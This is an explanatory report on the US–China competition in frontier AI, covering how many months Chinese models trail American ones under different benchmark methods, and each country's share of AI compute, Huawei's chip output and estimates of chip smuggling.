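# The US–China race for frontier AI: how large the lead is, when the risks fall, and how rivalry shapes them

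## The two rivals and what they are competing for

The United States and China are competing to build advanced AI, use it in their economies and adapt it for their armed forces. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the two far ahead of every other country. American companies build the most capable models. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that publishes on AI risk, estimates that Chinese companies have followed about six months behind, and the gap may now be growing.

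Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because a longer slowdown would let projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. On that view, the size of the gap matters for safety because each month of lead is a month that American developers could use for testing and safeguards. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

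### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by what models can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power. The highest capability rises quickly. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. By mid-September it ranked ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because four American companies had released newer models.

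These models are neural networks, very large sets of numbers (called parameters or weights) that determine what output follows from a given input. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a fragment of text) with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this process trillions of times.

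That repetition is why training needs so much compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. A common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where compute is a count of arithmetic operations. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Its training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit for adding up different chips, manages very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second on this kind of work. One H100 would need nearly 500 years, and ten thousand of them a little over two weeks. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the bill. Some designs use only part of the network for each token, and for these the rule counts only the parameters in use, so they cost less than their total size suggests.

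After pretraining a model, developers refine how it performs particular tasks, a stage called post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that pretraining builds the basic capabilities and takes substantial computing power, while post-training depends more directly on good data, including data that other models generate. A finished model still needs chips because it has to run each time it answers a user.

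Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American ones are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. He notes that the comparison is a bit generous to open-weight models, because many developers who publish weights keep the training data private.

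A government can withdraw a closed model because the weights sit on machines the company owns or rents. The US government abruptly withdrew two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, in June 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Nobody can withdraw Kimi K3 in this way. Any developer has been free to download, adapt and deploy it since July 27, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026), and copies on other people's computers stay there whatever Moonshot or Beijing decides later.

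### The companies and the governments

The five American companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which some recent reports call SpaceXAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026 with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

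Two of China's five main AI developers are technology giants: Alibaba, the e-commerce company that makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The other three are start-ups: DeepSeek, whose models share its name, Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes GLM. The giants can pay for AI out of their other businesses and reportedly hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, the start-ups make no profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

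So the developers on both sides are companies, and each government works on them from outside, with different tools.

Private investors pay for most American AI. The federal government's main role is deciding who else may have the technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls which chips may go to China, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests both American and Chinese models. The government's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance," which President Trump calls a national security imperative in the statement that opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

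Beijing does more planning. It published a national AI development plan in 2017 and has since added an "AI Plus" initiative to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Kyle Chan told a House committee that the state has also set up a $138 billion venture fund, with robotics as a key target, and he likened its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). State backing can slow developers as well as help them. 80,000 Hours reports that when the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

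### A short chronology

- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, which becomes the model for others to match.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a cheap model close to the best American ones, and Nvidia loses almost $600 billion of market value in a day.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes "Winning the Race", an AI plan which, as Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, explains, treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security.
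- Spring 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities raise serious national security concerns.
- July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3 in the middle of the month and releases its weights on July 27; on its Kimi blog the company concedes that the model still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
- September 2026: The United States and China announce a dialogue on AI, due to meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
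- November 2026: BIS tightens the rules on renting chips. Overseas data centers now need a license to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

In the last two entries, "super intelligence" means ordinary AI. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence", and American officials have since written "SI" where they used to write "AI". BIS (2026), for example, announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips", meaning ordinary AI chips. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that exceeds human abilities, which no government claims to have.

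### Three contests called "the race"

When American developers talk about a race, they usually mean the contest to build the most capable model. For many of them the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Chan describes as AI that can do basically any cognitive task a human can. The lead is the number of months between one side reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. The race has no agreed finishing line. Edelman thinks nothing will clearly mark the day somebody reaches AGI, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. American companies are also racing one another, which would push them forward even if China dropped out.

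The two countries are also competing to spread AI furthest through the economy. Chan describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously, but mainly as a way to improve factories, hospitals and offices. He says DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, but that it does not drive the industry as a whole. China is doing well on several counts. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the Chinese robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. However, downloads are free and show little about how much a model is used afterwards. American companies earn far more from their models, and Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the world leaders in self-driving cars.

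The two countries are also competing over military uses of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During that period, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, companies with defense business such as Palantir and Scale AI argued for more spending to counter China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government has put this in a written statement. The best general model is not necessarily the best one for weapons, since a drone or a targeting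 system needs AI that does a few things fast and reliably.

A country can lead in one of these contests and trail in another, and arguments about China often confuse them. Qian complains that people in Washington take China's strengths elsewhere as signs that it is about to overtake the United States at the frontier, and that they treat "ambitions as achievements". The complaint seems fair for robots and downloads. A thousand more robots on assembly lines, for example, would be weak evidence that a Chinese company can train a model as good as Anthropic's next one.

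The rest of this report focuses mainly on the contest to build the most capable model, because new and dangerous general abilities tend to appear first at the frontier. It covers adoption and military use where they change the risk. For example, revenue from wide adoption pays for the next round of chips, and a general's fear of falling behind may depend more on what the other side could do with a model than on the model's test scores.

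### Risk concentrated in time and in few hands

Concentration of risk has two meanings in this debate, and people who worry about one do not always worry about the other.

Risk can be concentrated in a short period. Suppose that in March an American company builds a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and that by September a Chinese company has released the weights of a model that can do the same. Hospitals, banks and power companies then have six months to repair flaws that they might otherwise have fixed over several years. The danger comes from how many flaws need attention at once and how soon the next model arrives, even though no single flaw is worse than before.

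Risk can also come from a small number of companies and two governments. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If one of them secures its data centers poorly, or gives in to a government that wants to use the machines against its opponents, the harm extends to many people who aren't its customers and had no say.

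A developer that publishes its model's weights makes power less concentrated, but it also gives the capability to everyone at once, including careless and hostile users. Keeping the weights closed leaves more time to prepare, but very few people decide how to use that time.

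## How many months separate American and Chinese models

Analysts estimate the lag by giving both countries' models the same tests, combining the results into one score per model, and finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. In 2026, estimates made this way ranged from about one month to about ten. Much of that spread comes from which tests the analysts chose and how they decided that one model had caught up with another.

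### From test scores to months

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with a method from exam design called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), come out as e^(θ − δ). When two models face the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds is the same on every task and depends only on the difference between their abilities. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of results.

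CAISI then stretches θ onto a more readable scale. Its later note on Kimi K3, as CAISI explains there, counts 400 points as a tenfold increase in the odds. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the multiple between 11 and 18 if the errors are independent.

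To express the gap in months, CAISI plots the leading American models by release date and fits a line through them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5 from August 2025, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. The American frontier had climbed roughly 460 points in that time. If it had climbed half as fast, the same 460-point gap would have meant a lag of about sixteen months. The lag in months therefore depends on how fast the leader improves as well as on the size of the gap in points.

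The lag also varies a great deal by subject. These are the shares of tasks that each model solved:

| Subject | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
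| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task. Calculating the odds from these percentages doesn't give a factor of 14 in any row. On the cyber test, for example, the ratio is only about five. The ratio probably shrinks because each test averages over easy tasks that both models solve and very hard ones that neither can.

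### The record since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability C should score about σ(a(C − D)). Epoch set the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through the end of 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score as of that day and counts the time since the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal.

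The longest gap followed GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024, partly because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of all its rivals, including American ones. It topped the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI, and no later model has led for even a third as long.

For the period since reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in September 2024, Epoch AI has also fitted a line to the frontier, which rises by 14 points a year. Every model on that line is American, so one can look up the date at which the American trend passed the score of each Chinese record-holder:

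| Chinese model | Release | ECI | American trend reached this score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 (Thinking) | July 2025 | 144.8 | March 2025 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | August 2025 | 7.6 |
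| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November 2025 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5.1 |

The figure for R1 is below Epoch's published minimum of four months, but the two aren't directly comparable because the published series uses a different rule and an older set of scores. The overall pattern is clear enough. R1 brought China closer than it had ever been, American companies then widened their lead for more than a year, and Chinese companies narrowed it somewhat in the summer of 2026. The individual lags are rough, since Kimi K3's score, for example, has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, or two months of American progress.

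These lags also make Chinese models look closer than they usually are, because they are measured on the day each model came out. Until the next Chinese model improves on it, the lag grows by a day every day. On July 15, 2026, the day before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the best Chinese model on the index was Qwen3.7-Max and the lag was 8.3 months. The next day it was 5.1. The drop reflected the timing of a release rather than three months of progress overnight, and either figure alone would give a poor idea of the usual lag.

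The American lead since the summer is harder to establish. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Epoch had found a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Alexander Barry, gives the same number, but for a separate index of hacking skills. The magazine almost certainly mistook the cyber figure for a general one, and Epoch does not appear to have published a general figure for that pair. Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, of three to six months for open-weight models in September, and forecasts that tighter chip rules and defenses against distillation could widen the gap to nine. Five to nine months seems a fair range for late 2026, with the upper half more likely if the autumn's American releases were as strong as they looked.

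### Why eight points can equal four months

Epoch publishes another figure that seems to clash with its own trend. From January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, which Epoch AI equates with four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take nearly seven:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open model counts as having caught up with an earlier closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, even if its central estimate is lower. Requiring a higher central estimate raises the gap from four months to six.

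The remaining month or so probably comes from the frontier moving in steps. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch's data for this comparison, just above GPT-5, from August 2025. No American model moved clearly beyond that level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, so Epoch starts counting in November and gets a gap of five months. The straight trend line would give well over seven. If K2.6 also beat Gemini 3 Pro in one resample out of twenty, the count would then start in December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and the gap would shrink to little more than four months.

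The four-month figure is a defensible estimate of how recently the two groups were too close to tell apart. Six or seven months is the better estimate of how long a Chinese company needs to reach a given American level. Epoch says even its own estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

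The gap between open and closed models also differs slightly from the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch finds that the two look much alike, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But in 2024 Meta's Llama models, which were open and American, narrowed the open-closed gap without bringing China any closer.

### Comparisons that show almost no gap

Several widely quoted comparisons give a percentage where CAISI and Epoch give months, and they make the lead look tiny.

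Stanford's annual AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7% in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating. But Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing how often voters are expected to prefer one model over another. A 39-point lead means that voters should prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That is a slim margin, but it measures which answers people like, and most people don't ask questions hard enough to separate two very good models.

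Any percentage of a capability score has the same problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 6% below it on Epoch's, even though both organizations place DeepSeek close to GPT-5.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, compares models' scores on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. The gap was 3% in October 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. LiveBench scores have a real zero, so percentage gaps between them are meaningful, but they also have a ceiling of 100, and near the ceiling large differences in ability produce small differences in score.

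CAISI's formula shows how strong this effect can be. Take a leader whose odds are 14 times the follower's, the gap that CAISI found in May, and suppose that all the tasks in a test are equally hard:

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 43 points |
| 90% | 39% | 51 points |
| 99% | 88% | 11 points |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3 points |

The lag is eight months in every row. A test is saturated when the best models score close to full marks, because their scores then no longer show which is better. In December 2025, CAISI reported that on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.5, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released almost ten months later, scored 89.3, and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On CVE-Bench, a cyber test that is further from saturation, the three models scored 26.7, 50.5 and 65.6. MMLU-Pro alone would suggest that K2 Thinking had caught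 up with GPT-5 and that Chinese models had barely improved in 2025.

Tests that are still very hard can exaggerate a lead, because a follower scoring near the bottom can look further behind than it is. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) compares Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 13 against 26 on long programming tasks, but 81 against 85 on shorter command-line tasks. This is one reason Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reject using one fixed set of benchmarks for all periods, since each benchmark suits the models of its own era. Epoch and CAISI address this by combining many tests and estimating how hard each one is.

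The Artificial Analysis index seems to show the opposite trend to Bloomberg's. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in July 2026 the top three models, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, were within three points of one another. By late November the best American model led the best Chinese one by 18 points, 65 to 47.

Newer American models account for some of that, but Artificial Analysis also kept changing the test. In August, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GLM-5.3 scored 60, seven points more than its predecessor GLM-5.2, according to the company's own post, which Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60* relays. That puts GLM-5.2 at 53. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* lists Opus 5 at 51 and GLM-5.2 at 39. Neither model had changed, but both scores fell by at least 12 points and the gap grew from 10 points to 12. Before the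 November comparison, Artificial Analysis changed its method again, adding a measure of how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models did somewhat worse. The 18-point gap therefore reflects both new models and new tests, so the difference between July's figure and November's doesn't measure changes in the models alone.

The estimated lag can change by months with the choice of index, even when the method stays the same. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026), compares Kimi K3 with the American models that score just below and just above it. On the Artificial Analysis index, those models were 1.2 to 1.6 months older than K3, and on the ECI they were 4.4 to 5.3 months older. Using trend lines instead of neighboring models gives lags of 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively. scaling01 prefers the ECI because agent tasks and short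 coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 considers a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI does seem the better guide for questions about dangerous new abilities, though a company choosing a model for its office software might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

### Public tests, private tests and developers' own figures

Companies know which benchmarks journalists and customers will look at. They can train on similar problems and choose the version of a model that scores best, and the text they collect from the internet sometimes includes the benchmark questions. None of this has to be deliberate. A private test is harder to prepare for because its questions stay secret.

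Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 after he did this work, fitted this pattern on two private tests. It was about seven months behind on one of unusual machine-learning problems and a year behind on one of trick questions that call for common sense. But on a third, a new exam of office work, it beat an OpenAI model that was two months old. Artificial Analysis published that exam after Zhipu had released GLM-5.2, so Zhipu could not have trained for it. Preparation for known tests probably explains part of the Chinese gains on public benchmarks, but it can't explain all of them.

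Chinese developers' own reports give the most favorable picture of their models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of two months, while CAISI found eight. DeepSeek's numbers may be accurate. CAISI reran one, the science test GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. The two sides mostly disagree about which tests to count. Moonshot's launch figures for Kimi K3 also depend on which tests are counted. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs itself, K3's first results were below those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

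CAISI's choice of tests has also drawn criticism. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where users called the DeepSeek evaluation "a hit piece" and objected to its use of unpublished tests. The suspicion has some basis, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and the administration's AI plan orders it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI should expect scrutiny when the secretary overseeing it wants a particular result, but outsiders cannot fully check its work if the tests are unpublished.

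The weighting deserves at least as much attention as the secrecy. CAISI weights its five subjects equally. In the V4 Pro evaluation, cyber and abstract reasoning had one test each, so each of those tests counted for a fifth of the total, while three mathematics tests shared a fifth. PortBench, one of two software tests, counted for a tenth. The cyber test, the abstract reasoning test and PortBench showed by far the widest gaps, and together they made up half the total. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's cyber score statistically from a subset of the tasks. Someone who cared more about science and mathematics could just as reasonably give those subjects more weight and get a shorter lag.

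Two things support CAISI's estimate of eight months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. And Epoch, which is not government-backed, reached nearly the same answer with different tests, scoring V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0. But Epoch scored two other Chinese models from the same month, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, slightly above V4 Pro, so eight months may be a little too long for China as a whole, though probably by only a month or so.

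### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these estimates use the dates on which companies released their models. The companies had the models earlier, and for a government worried about what a rival can already do, that earlier date may matter more. If both sides wait equally long between finishing a model and releasing it, the delays cancel out. Otherwise,

true lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

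American companies can use a model internally for weeks before announcing it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, six weeks after its employees gained access to a version of it on February 24. If a Chinese company matched Mythos and released its own model within two weeks of finishing it, the measured lag would be a month too short. scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could by itself add about a month to their delay.

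Little is known about how far Chinese companies' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. Zhipu reportedly postponed its releases in the autumn of 2026 because it had lost access to advanced chips. If it had already trained the models and lacked only the chips to serve customers, it is in a better position than its release dates suggest. If it couldn't finish the training, it fell behind. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the same uncertainty applies to any model that a Chinese company has built and kept for itself.

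Another difficulty is that the usual lag is counted back from the best Chinese model to the American model it has matched, which leaves out any stronger American models since. For example, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, well above Kimi K3, but including it does not change K3's lag. A forward-looking measure would estimate how long China will take to reach 161. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that this would happen in March 2027 based on the overall Chinese trend, 11 months after Mythos was announced, or in December 2026 based on Moonshot's faster progress, between eight and nine months after the announcement. Epoch later scored K3 almost two points higher than scaling01 had assumed, so China could reach 161 sooner than projected.

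## Who has the computing power

Chinese developers have stayed within five to nine months of the American frontier with a small fraction of the compute. Epoch AI has made three estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute: 15%, just over 5% and about 10%. They differ mainly because Epoch counted something different each time.

### What each estimate counts

| What Epoch counted | As of | China | United States |
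|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known chip clusters, by location | May 2025 | 15% | about 75% |
| Chips owned, leaving out smuggled ones | End of 2025 | just over 5% | over 70% (five companies alone) |
| Chips delivered since 2022, by destination | October 2026 | about 10% | 72% |

The 15% comes from a list of clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work on one job. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 of them from public information, and in May 2025 Epoch AI added up their performance by country. The list leaves out clusters whose owners don't disclose them, so the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data, treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound. But the share also depends on how many American clusters are missing, so the true figure could have been above or below 15%.

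The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch used company accounts and analysts' estimates to divide the chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei among their buyers. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned a little over a million of the world's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

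Epoch AI reached the 10% figure by using customs records and Chinese chip production data to work out which country the chips ended up in. Smuggling probably explains most of the difference from the ownership figure. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding those to the ownership figure gives China about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total.

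China's share did not fall by two-thirds between May and December 2025, as a quick look at the table might suggest. Epoch does say that the Chinese share of chips owned has declined over time, but it is easier to see why from quantities measured the same way at both dates:

| H100-equivalents | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide to date | about 7 million | about 20 million |
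| Compute available to OpenAI | 400,000 | 1.7 million |
| Smuggled into China since January 2024 (median estimate) | 160,000 | 660,000 |

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A country keeps its share of new chips only if its own purchases and production grow as fast.

A chip can be owned in one country, located in a second and used from a third. Suppose a Singaporean company buys Nvidia chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Beijing. The chips count toward Malaysia by location and Singapore by ownership, but any model the developer trains on them is Chinese. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their compute, OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore warns that its data show who owns chips, not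 who uses them.

For a race between developers, the computing power each one uses is the better measure, but it is the hardest to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos and serving smaller customers. Even so, OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, about as much computing power as all companies in China owned combined, including smuggled chips.

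### Legal imports

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to stay within American export limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips have only about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s.

An H100's worth of processing power works out at roughly $80,000 in legal H20s. In two of the smuggling cases that Epoch lists, H100s cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price, and smugglers may charge one and a half to two times that. A smuggled H100 could therefore be much cheaper than the equivalent H20s. This comparison understates the H20's value a little, because running finished models depends heavily on memory, and the H20 does better at that work than its processing speed suggests.

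### Huawei

In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least on paper, partly because official Nvidia exports had stopped. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

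Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips this year use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in large quantities.

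With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, slightly more than this year. Its output would still shrink to about 1% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia would by then be making nearly 100 million. Epoch breaks the gap down into memory supply and processing per unit of memory. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM and would get nine times as much processing out of each gigabyte:

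11 × 9 ≈ 100.

Even if Huawei got ten times as much memory from smuggling as it gets from Chinese suppliers, its 2028 output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's. Without smuggled memory, Huawei does better when Epoch compares chips by memory speed, which matters most for running models, but its 2028 output is still only 3.2% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates this shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images to work out when each building opened, partly by looking for moving fans on the cooling towers. The site had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026. The later figure is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the Tennessee data center that belongs to xAI's parent company, SpaceX. Horinger also needs about twice as much power for the same amount of compute as OpenAI's data centers did at the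 end of 2025.

### Smuggling

Epoch estimated smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents across a dozen cases. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than its data centers appeared to hold. Most of the allegations are unproven, so Epoch discounted them. It then scaled the total up on the assumption that investigators catch between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, most likely about a quarter.

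For the Chinese side, where selling these chips is legal, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one probably sells in a year. The export-side estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the dealer-side estimate has a median of 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute at the median and more than half at the top of the range.

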